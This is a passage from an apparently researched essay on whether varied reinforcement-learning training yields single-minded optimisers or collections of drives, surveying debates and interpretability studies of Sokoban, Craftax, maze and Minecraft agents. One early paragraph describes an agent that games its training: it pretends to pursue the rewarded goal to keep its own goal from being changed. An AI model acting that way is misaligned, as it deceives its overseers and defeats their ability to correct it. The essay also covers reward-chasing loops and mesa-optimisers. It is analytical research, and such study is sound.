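The same critic doubts that the argument predicts anything. If an agent trained on a million tasks wants iron, a defender can always reply that the tasks weren't varied enough, or that training had not yet removed the extra goal. The claim is then only that enough training to produce a single-minded optimiser will produce one. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance how much variety is enough. In the experiments with keys and chests, the figure was about 10% of levels, but that was for one proxy in one game, and the essay's argument requires a figure that covers every proxy at once.

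The author accepts that the argument describes an ideal but replies that real training approximates it, because each new environment carries information about the rewarded goal and so rules out more of the alternatives. The critic answers that the agent may store this information as a fact about the world without changing its goals.

A further objection concerns an agent that wants iron and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. It can protect its own goal by pursuing whatever the trainers reward. It then scores as well as an agent that shares the trainers' goal, so selection for high scores can't separate the two. The author replies that such an agent has in effect come to pursue the rewarded goal, except in situations where it would stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of these. The critic thinks those remaining situations are the ones that matter.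 Because the objection requires an agent that understands its own training, it has little force for a Craftax network and more for a language model.

Other replies concern whether gradient descent would ever reach the predicted design. Commenters on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* point out that a design can be stable, meaning training would no longer change it, even if no series of updates leads to it. A collection of drives that succeeds on every training task is also stable. So is an agent that has stopped trying new things, because training can only reinforce or discourage what the agent does.

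An agent's behaviour can keep it from getting the rewards that would change that behaviour. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, a boat may drift in a circle around a lagoon early in training and pick up points there. The reward strengthens the circling, and the boat then rarely reaches the finish line, so it gets few chances to learn that finishing is better. Similarly, suppose a strong chess program is given a new reward for marching its king out in front of enemy pawns. The program already avoids every position that leads there, so it never receives the new reward and never learns from it.

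The author replies that if a series of small improvements leads from a collection of drives to an explicit optimiser, gradient descent will follow it. The essay gives no independent reason to think such a series exists. On exploration, the author argues that a process that can produce generally capable agents must reward inventive solutions. It therefore needs agents that explore widely, and these are more likely to stumble on the behaviour that earns the most reward. The chess program would be an unusual case under such a process, although the gap between what an agent does and what would earn reward could still be too large for exploration to cross.

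### Producing new methods on the spot

In response to the charge of circularity, the author defines "sufficiently varied" more specifically. Training is varied enough when the agent's memory can't hold rules of thumb for everything it will meet, so it needs some way to produce new ones as it goes.

If CoastRunners changed from one episode to the next, the agent could have to race in space, control a realistic ship, design the fastest boat or train the best pilot. A habit of steering towards the next buoy would be useless in most of these episodes. They would have only winning in common, so the agent would have to work out what winning means in each one and then find a method. Since training rewards the methods that win, the author expects the part of the agent that produces methods to aim at winning and to override older habits that no longer help.

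Critics agree that a capable agent needs something like this, but doubt that it has to control the agent. They quote nostalgebraist, who compares human capabilities to powerful tools that people can apply to many different subgoals, with no fixed goal directing them. Hunger, for instance, can lead a person to plan how to find food in an unfamiliar city, and an agent's drives could prompt it to plan in the same way. One critic adds that learning to solve problems helps an agent pursue any goal, because the world has the same structure whatever the goal.

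The author's best counterexample is a boat that likes making elegant circles and makes one before each race, but gets reward only for winning. Training reinforces what the boat did when it races better than usual, but not when its circle is prettier than usual. Shorter circles also let it win sooner, so training gradually shrinks them. The taste for circles never becomes more sophisticated and may eventually disappear.

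For such a taste to develop, the boat would have to get better at circles within an episode by using its memory, without changes to its weights. The author calls this a crux, because if agents can easily learn to improve within an episode at things training doesn't reward, there is much less reason to expect wrapper-minds. The critic thinks networks with memory could do this, and notes that temporal-difference learning changes weights even at steps with no reward.

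The counterexample works because circles contribute nothing to winning. But a Craftax agent that gets better at gathering wood finishes more tools, so training reinforces the improvement. The mechanism that weakens a taste for circles would therefore strengthen a taste for useful means such as wood, at least until the agent gathers more than it can use. Earlier in the comments on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, its author had already acknowledged that real training will reinforce things that lead to winning and may leave an agent that values many of them.

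### Deep and shallow problem-solving

AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo argued about a related question in online conversations in September 2021. They discussed how far an AI system's skill at advanced science brings with it a general ability to pursue goals in the world.

Yudkowsky held that minds which solve hard problems share a deep pattern of searching for actions whose predicted results score well. He compared this to driving, where a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, whatever its designers intended. He argued that rules can't replace the search because reality is complicated, so even a simple goal may need complicated behaviour, and a list of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" would have to be impossibly long. For example, people get food in very different places, so something in them must be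 searching, however imperfectly, for actions that end in food.

Ngo thought agents could have this ability to different degrees, depending on their training. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours might understand the results very well but lose track of what it was doing over a month, because its training never required a long memory. He also suspected that people seek power partly because of what they evolved to do, and that a system trained to answer questions might lack such motives. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then handled passages of about 4,000. Ngo replied that a tenfold extension didn't surprise him.

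The debate is more about how trained agents work than about what they want. If Yudkowsky is right, varied and difficult tasks favour agents that search for ways to reach a result, but he did not conclude that it would be the result their trainers rewarded. When Ngo suggested training an AI to value obedience, Yudkowsky replied that optimising hard for one thing tends to produce agents that want things correlated with it in their circumstances. A planner that wants resources would fit his view as well as one that wants to finish its task. Both men relied mostly on analogies, and neither proposed an experiment to settle how much variety it takes to produce agents that search in this way.

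### Agents that receive their objective as an input

Some agents have training that directly rewards changing aims. A *goal-conditioned* agent receives a description of its current objective along with its observations. Its policy can be written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ given goal $g$. Training raises the average reward over many goals:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, g)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_g(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

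where $r_g$ is the reward for goal $g$. Suppose an agent faces ten equally common goals, and each requires it to enter a different one of ten rooms before the episode ends. An agent that ignores the description and always enters its favourite room succeeds one time in ten. Reading the description therefore raises its score tenfold. An agent that always faces the same list, like the standard Craftax agent, has no such incentive.

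In 2021 DeepMind built a large example, XLand, a set of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms, coloured objects and sometimes other players. A goal might be to hold one object, to bring two others together, or to stay out of an opponent's sight, and harder goals combine several of these. The agent gets reward while the goal is satisfied. The researchers generated tasks automatically and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

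The researchers then tested the agents on goals and worlds held out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on almost every generated test task that a person could complete. On unfamiliar tasks, they often moved objects around until an arrangement earned reward. DeepMind described this as a general behaviour that helps across many tasks. It could be a sensible way to find out what works, or a habit that nearly every training task had rewarded.

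DeepMind trained AdA, a 2023 agent, in an extended version of XLand where objects could turn into others when they touched. The rules for these changes were sometimes hidden, so the agent had to discover them. It got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones, although its weights stayed fixed. On new tasks, its score rose over a few attempts, about as fast as human players' did. It explored at first and then used what it had found.

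AdA shows that training can produce agents that learn quickly within an episode through memory alone. But the agents improved at the goal they were given, so this doesn't show that an agent would use the same ability to refine a preference that training neither rewards nor penalises.

Goal-conditioned training is the clearest case of variety weakening drives. An agent that preferred yellow objects would do worse in XLand, where the colour that matters keeps changing. Success on new objectives doesn't rule out every drive, however, because they use the same kinds of objects and relations as the old ones, so a habit that helped with nearly all of them would go unnoticed. One could look for such a habit by assigning a goal that is satisfied from the start and that moving objects could only undo. An agent that aims only at its objective would stand still, while one with a drive to experiment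 would push objects around. The goal-conditioned Craftax agent of 2026 would allow a similar test with wood.

### What such agents must know

An agent that can pursue many objectives needs to know how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. It assumes an environment with finitely many situations, all fully visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The environment's rules never change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other.

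Each goal the agent receives requires some condition to hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Researchers can combine goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if its chance of success on every goal of depth at most $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

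Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. The theorem states that for depths above 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses an agent's choices between incompatible goals to estimate probabilities in its environment. In a simplified case, a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent will pull it 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it prefers "more than $k$" for every $k$ below 70 and "at most $k$" from 70 upwards, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, even though the agent never reports that probability.

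For a true probability of 0.7, an agent with no failures at depth 101 gives an estimate within about 0.065. An agent with half the best possible chance of success still gives one within about 0.092. Quadrupling the depth roughly halves the error bound. Rare events are harder to estimate. At the same depth, the bound for a probability of 0.01 is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be competent and know little about unusual outcomes.

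A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Even if they choose perfectly, their choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The need to learn how the world works comes from having to complete long sequences of subgoals.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Agents that had learned from more experience handled deeper goals, and the average error of the model recovered from their choices fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly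 at random.

The result makes ignorance a less likely explanation for drives. If a general agent keeps collecting wood when wood is useless, its policy probably still contains information about what wood does. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have the information and still act on habit.

The theorem is also compatible with an agent wanting things beyond its assigned goal. A goal that the agent must reach "eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that gathers wood for a thousand steps before completing the task has the same zero failure rate on that goal as one that completes it directly. A world model also doesn't rank outcomes, so two agents with the same accurate model could want different things. The theorem takes the goals as given. Richens and colleagues cite several agents,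 including one from 2025, that can follow new goals of this formal kind without further training. They suggest using the procedure to find out why such agents misbehave.

### What every task rewards

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including knowledge, perception and language. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) replies that a single number is a poor way to represent several objectives that can conflict. Neither position settles what the agent ends up wanting. The squirrel gains knowledge because it helps with getting food, but it might still come to seek knowledge when no food is at stake.

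In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many of the accidental correlations behind goal misgeneralisation. But many real tasks require the agent to acquire resources, so training could keep reinforcing that goal across all of them. They note that this is not accidental, because whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks is likely to be useful for many other purposes too, which is what makes a subgoal convergent.

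Variety affects the two kinds of means differently, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for collecting an item when the task needs it and loses 1 point for collecting it when the task doesn't. Working out whether the task needs the item takes time, which loses the agent 0.1 points. The average scores per task are as follows.

| Agent | Item useful in 1% of tasks | Item useful in 95% of tasks |
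|---|---|---|
| Always collects the item | −0.89 | 9.45 |
| Works out each time whether to collect it | 0 | 9.40 |
| Never collects the item | 0 | 0 |

Varied tasks strongly penalise a drive for the rarely useful item. For the item that is nearly always useful, the drive scores slightly better than working out whether the item is needed, because thinking loses more points on average than the occasional wasted trip. These numbers are invented, and scarcity can reverse the second result. If a wasted trip loses 10 points because it ruins a tight schedule, the drive averages 9.0 and the agent that works out what it needs still gets 9.4.

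So the essay's second premise, that every proxy fails somewhere, is too weak to support its conclusion. The failures also have to be frequent or serious enough to outweigh the convenience of the drive. For a drive to gather resources, a designer could arrange this by including many tasks in which gathering them wastes time the agent needs. Without such tasks, adding variety may even strengthen a general drive relative to narrower ones, because only the general drive earns reward in each new task.

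Even then, the training doesn't necessarily produce an unconditional drive. AdA explored less once it had learned enough, as would an agent with well-tuned curiosity or a planner that explored only to reach its goal. These two would behave differently if they already had all the information their goal required and could learn more by giving up a little reward.

Kokotajlo suggests three drives, curiosity, a desire for resources and boredom, each of which would help on many tasks. Boredom is perhaps the least obvious, but highly repetitive situations are often traps, and an agent that gets out of them by trying something new will tend to do better. For example, an agent stuck against a wall in a game benefits from disliking repetition, whatever its goal.

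Kokotajlo notes that drives for useful subgoals are a narrow class among all the possible proxies. This is a good reason to doubt any prediction that training on one game will produce a particular drive. The objection weakens somewhat as tasks become more varied, because most other proxies stop earning high reward. A preference for the top-right corner fails in most mazes, while a preference for information seldom does. But the goal the trainers intended earns high reward on every task by design, and Kokotajlo also asks why an agent would settle on a proxy instead.

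Narrow proxies can also survive if the tasks, however varied, share an accidental feature. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that first learns to use a computer by playing thousands of different games, many of which display a score, and then moves on to office work, which mostly has no scores. The AI might still want to make such numbers go up, in which case a score counter added to its workplace chat program would distract it from its job.

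Kokotajlo and two other forecasters guessed at the goals of an imagined AI system, and their guesses reflect how unsettled this question is. None of the three thought reinforcement was more likely to feature prominently in its goals than proxies or convergent subgoals. But we can't tell from their figures how likely they thought a drive for knowledge or resources was, because they grouped those drives with every other proxy, including the score counter.

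## Planning and reflexes found inside trained agents

Researchers often can't tell from an agent's behaviour how it is organised, so they have begun to examine what happens inside its network between the observation and the action. They have found planning in agents that solve box-pushing puzzles, but an agent that plays Craftax seems to rely mostly on reflexes.

### Reading a network and changing it

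As a network processes an observation, each layer produces a set of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that reads a fact from these numbers, such as which item the agent will collect next. For each possible answer $k$, the probe calculates a score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights of the same length. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers fit the weights to recorded episodes, in which they can see what the agent went on to do, and then test the probe on new episodes.

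An accurate probe may still reveal little about the network. The information it predicts may be obvious from the observation alone, so researchers usually fit a second probe to the raw observation as a baseline. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether it does use the information, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

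The simplest intervention adds $w_k$ to the activations, which raises the score for answer $k$. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ holds the probe's weights for the desired answer. If the score is 5 and $\alpha$ is 30, the formula raises the score to 30. It leaves scores above 30 unchanged. Researchers can also change the network's own weights, which alters how it responds to every later observation.

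### A Craftax agent without a readable goal

In a preliminary study in 2025, a researcher tried both kinds of intervention on an agent that plays Craftax. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights and access to its past observations. It trained with PPO for 1 billion steps on the usual achievements. The researcher chose Craftax because its tasks depend on one another and require shared skills such as fighting and navigation. Tasks like these might favour a general reasoning process that the agent can aim at different goals. Such an agent might store its current goal in its activations, where an experimenter could overwrite it.

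The researcher fitted probes to predict the agent's next achievement, which item it would gather next, which it would craft next and which square it would next interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were the baseline probes. The surroundings and the inventory often make it clear what the agent should do next. Steering the agent with the probes' weights also failed to make it pursue other goals.

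The probe result is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem. An agent standing at a table with enough wood and no pickaxe will make a pickaxe whether it plans or reacts, and a baseline probe can predict this from the inventory. A more informative test would use only situations where the observation doesn't determine the next step.

The second approach looked for goals in the network's weights. It had three steps:

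1. The researcher trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for instance one that paid only for killing cows. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.
2. The researcher took the weights that had changed most and put their new values into the original agent, a procedure known as *grafting*.
3. The researcher then measured how much of the new reward the grafted agent earned, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

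Other copies of the agent were retrained with reward only for killing snails, zombies or skeletons, for making torches or arrows, for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, or for placing stone on water or lava. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) from a retrained copy to the original agent was enough to make the original do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

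Five retraining runs on the same task, each in different worlds, changed many of the same important weights, whereas five random selections of 25,000 weights from 5 million would have almost none in common. Related tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also shared many weights. When the researcher grafted the weights for two tasks at once, averaging any that the tasks shared, the agent mostly pursued both.

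The researcher concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which an experimenter can partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that could serve a different goal. Training a copy to gather coal may only strengthen its coal-gathering reflexes. But the researcher considered the evidence inconclusive. The grafted weights might instead evaluate how attractive each action is for a given goal, although this looked more like an immediate association than the result of a plan. The study also did not establish whether the method could direct the agent towards a goal it had not already learned in training.

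The grafts fit a collection of drives better than a central planner. Different tasks changed partly different sets of weights, and two of these sets could operate together. If one planner served every goal, each new goal might be expected to change the same small set. Still, the experiment doesn't show that the original agent had a drive for cows. It had learned to kill cows because killing the first one earned a reward, and the graft may have turned this skill into a constant pursuit. The study also sets the original agent's score on each task at 0, so its results don't show how many cows that agent killed after the first, a number that would have been useful for the surplus test.

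### A puzzle agent that plans

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the version most of these studies use, the agent has to place four boxes. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 for pushing one off. It gets 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 at every step.

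Guez and colleagues designed the network used in these studies in 2019. It has three layers that run three times before each move and carry their activations over to the next move. Its training was model-free, and it had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. They noticed that the network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, and suggested that it was planning.

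Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this suggestion in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer but did far better than the baseline. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

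These paths grew as the network ran. Some extended forwards from a box, others extended backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the network first marked a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

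Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. When they changed the third layer, the agent followed the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of trials. When the choice was between routes for a box, the success rate was 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 28% and 4% of trials, respectively.

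In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels, and their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. An intervention on a single box movement worked in 49% of cases on average. Many failures were pushes that would have jammed the box, which the agent seemed to avoid. When the researchers allowed any alternative direction that didn't cause an obvious jam, they could change the movement in 82.5% of cases. If they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one, which an agent following a stored route would not have done.

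They also fitted probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. Both had some success, but intervening with them changed the agent's behaviour in at most about 15% of cases. An agent can therefore plan without storing its next subgoal in a form that an experimenter can use to steer it. This affects how to read the Craftax study, whose probes looked for similar facts, such as the next item.

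### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the calculation through the network's weights. Each layer has 32 *channels*, grids of activations that match the grid of the game. In some channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there should go in a certain direction. These *path channels* let the researchers read the plan without a probe. The plan forms roughly as follows:

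1. The network activates path channels around the boxes and targets.
2. Each time a layer runs, it extends the paths by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight ahead and turns mainly when the way is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
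4. If two paths would move the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what 37 of the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, while doing the same to the 37 channels outside this group reduced it by only 10.5%. The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to extend the agent's abilities. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

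Taufeeque and colleagues call this an example of a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the path channels to a learned value function, because activations at targets and obstacles spread along the paths and help the agent choose between them.

This learned value differs from the reward. A planner that copied the reward would rate longer paths lower, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't measure length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box to a target, and it then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The difference does no harm in ordinary levels, but it shows that model-free training can produce a planner whose internal measure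 of success only approximates the reward.

### Pausing to think

The puzzle agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it does this to gain time for planning, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1.

Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage. The agent's plan improves about 60% faster per step while it circles than at comparable moments when it does not. Giving the agent six steps to think before it moves removes about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also made the agent stand still whenever it was about to circle. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps on the path it would have taken after circling.

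They also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents replaced some of their circling with standing still, as expected if the circling served to gain time. A small share of circles may still be accidental.

Circling makes sense because mistakes lose the agent a lot of reward. Six extra steps reduce its reward by 0.6, while finishing a level adds 10. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points, or somewhat less when we count the other losses from an unsolvable level. An observer who saw only the walking could easily have mistaken the circling for a drive, when it was a means to a better plan.

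### A maze agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

The evidence is more mixed for the agent that learned to look for cheese in the top right corner of a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at that corner. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

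Three distances predicted fairly well whether the agent would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. Predictions based on them were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This is odd for a planner, since walls can make the path to nearby cheese long. It suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates an attraction to it, as in a compromise between two goals that depends on the situation.

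Mini and colleagues looked at a layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. In 11 of the channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by representing where the cheese is.

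The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of the 32,768 in that layer. This often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The agent was harder to steer to locations far from the route to the top right corner.

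They also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner increased the agent's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not reduce that tendency. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

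These edits come close to the retargeting test, but they probably change the agent's perception more than its goal. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Editing an activation makes the agent behave as if the cheese were somewhere else, so the agent is still acting on an attraction to cheese. The researchers did not show that the agent could pursue a new goal with the same skill, or that it planned its route.

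### Misdirected behaviour in Minecraft

In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues examined VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights. It first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video, then was trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins by chopping four logs from the nearest tree. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2%.

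Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held him still with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, but the main fault seems to be in perception, since the agent was still trying to get wood.

Two other trials give more direct evidence about drives. In one, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earned 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree. This is a conflict test, but the researchers describe only two attempts, and the agent chose the tree in one and the diamond in the other.

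In the other trial, the agent started with enough logs to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. This looks like a drive to chop trees at the start of an episode, whatever the agent already has. But the researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this behaviour again, and in most of them the agent used the logs sensibly. They present such trials as anecdotes. The agent could also have learned the habit by imitating people, who nearly always start a game by chopping wood, rather than from reward.

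VPT's memory covers only about the last six seconds, although the agent takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. It attends mostly to the last few frames and to a few earlier ones, such as the one where it broke a block. Jucys and colleagues suggest that these frames help it identify which stage of the task it has reached. If so, it could complete a long task by responding to each stage in turn, without a plan for the whole. When the researchers wiped its memory at every step, it could barely chop one log.

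They also tried to prevent the attacks on the villager by blocking any attack the agent was less than 99% certain about. The agent left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass, because the safeguard also blocked attacks it needed for digging.

### When planning appears

The four agents differ in several ways that could explain why only one clearly plans.

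| Agent | Objective in training | Damage from one wrong move | Search for a plan inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Put every box on a target | Can make the level unsolvable | Found a plan that controls behaviour |
| Craftax | Complete many achievements | Usually small, except in danger | Found no sign of one |
| Maze | Reach the cheese | A few wasted steps | Not carried out |
| VPT | Make a diamond pickaxe | Usually small, except in danger | Not carried out |

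An agent clearly doesn't need many objectives to plan. The Sokoban agent plans with only one, but the layout changes in every level, so it cannot memorise a route. The Craftax agent has dozens of achievements to pursue and still shows no sign of a long-range plan. Both results would fit the definition of sufficient variety in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, which depends on whether the agent needs new methods, not on how many tasks it has.

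The need for foresight probably matters more. A Sokoban agent that pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target will make many levels unsolvable. But a Craftax agent that chops a tree when it lacks wood and makes a tool when it can will complete many achievements in roughly the right order. The list of achievements guides the agent, because each basic tool earns a reward and makes the next one possible.

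Time to think also helps, but may not be essential. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a version of their agent that ran only once per move, in a different kind of network that played Sokoban, and in an agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why extra time may not be enough. In its model, an agent learns to think when thinking changes its internal state in a way that leads to better actions, which requires the agent to already have useful behaviours that thinking can trigger.

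Planning can also depend on the situation within a single game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network in Leela, a strong chess program, considers future moves in certain positions even without the program's usual search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned expectations can override its look-ahead. So a network may work out a good line of play and then make a more habitual move.

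Agents trained in open-ended worlds can also develop more than simple reflexes. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes small model-free agents in one such world. They went back to places with resources and explored where they were uncertain. Researchers usually associate this behaviour with model-based agents, although behaviour alone doesn't establish that these agents plan.

The comparison cannot isolate one cause because both the games and the networks differ. The Sokoban network has one group of activations for each square and runs repeatedly, which suits it to tracing paths across a board. The Craftax agent is a transformer without this structure. Training each network on the other's game would help show whether the game or the network made the difference.

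### What these methods can miss

A probe can fail even when the network has the information, because the information is stored in a form that a linear formula cannot read or because the researcher looked for the wrong thing. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a value for each plan, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network did not compare several plans and pick the best. A year later, they studied the network more closely and found competing paths, with activations that act somewhat like values. The Craftax agent may likewise contain plans that nobody has looked for in the right way.

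Finding a plan inside an agent doesn't establish what the agent's goal is. Every Sokoban level has the same aim, so the experiments show how the agent pursues that aim but not what it would do if the aim changed. None of them tested whether it would keep pushing boxes after that became pointless.

The networks are also small. The Sokoban agent has about 1.3 million weights, the maze agent 3.5 million and the Craftax agent 5 million. Even VPT is far smaller than leading language models. Most of the findings come from studying one trained network each, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other Sokoban networks. Jucys and colleagues warn that a VPT trained from a different random start might treat the villager differently.

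Arghal and colleagues have begun to apply similar methods to language models. They probe a model's activations for both its representation of the maze and its plan, so they can judge its moves against what it appears to believe about the maze. Such a probe could help with the removal test, whose result depends on what the agent believes.

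## How drives and planning combine in one agent

A single network can contain both a planner and something that overrides it, as when the chess network computes a good line of play and then makes a more habitual move. If a Craftax agent had learned drives for food and ore and could also plan, its behaviour would depend on whether the drives or the planning controlled its actions. That could change during training, or as the agent reasoned about its goals.

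### Reflexes first, planning later

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple account in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. An AI trained by gradient descent first learns reflexes for its task. Later, some of these may combine into a planning module on top of the rest. At first the planner is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the network learns to rely on the reflexes. With enough training, the planner improves and gains control more often. Alexander suggests that in people, whether planning or instinct controls behaviour at any moment depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has been reinforced more in the past.

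AI systems could therefore suffer from weakness of will. A person can plan to stop eating crisps and then finish the bag, and an AI could likewise form a good plan but act on a reflex instead. Alexander thinks we will probably get single-minded AIs eventually, but that weak-willed ones may come first. He bases this on how willpower seems to work in people, and says he doesn't know how true this account is.

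Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed the reverse order for animals, in which planning controls behaviour early and habit takes over with practice. The two accounts are compatible because they cover different periods. A rat that meets a new lever can already plan, whereas an untrained network has to learn how. A network could therefore become better at planning over a long training run and still form habits on tasks it repeats often.

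Reflexes should last longest where the planner rarely takes control, because training then provides little evidence that the planner does better. Suppose an agent's reflexes win 90% of fights and its planner would win 95%, but the planner takes control in only one fight in a hundred. Over a thousand fights, the planner would act in ten and win about 9.5 of them on average, compared with 9 for the reflexes, and a difference that small could easily have no effect on training.

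### Drives that use the planner

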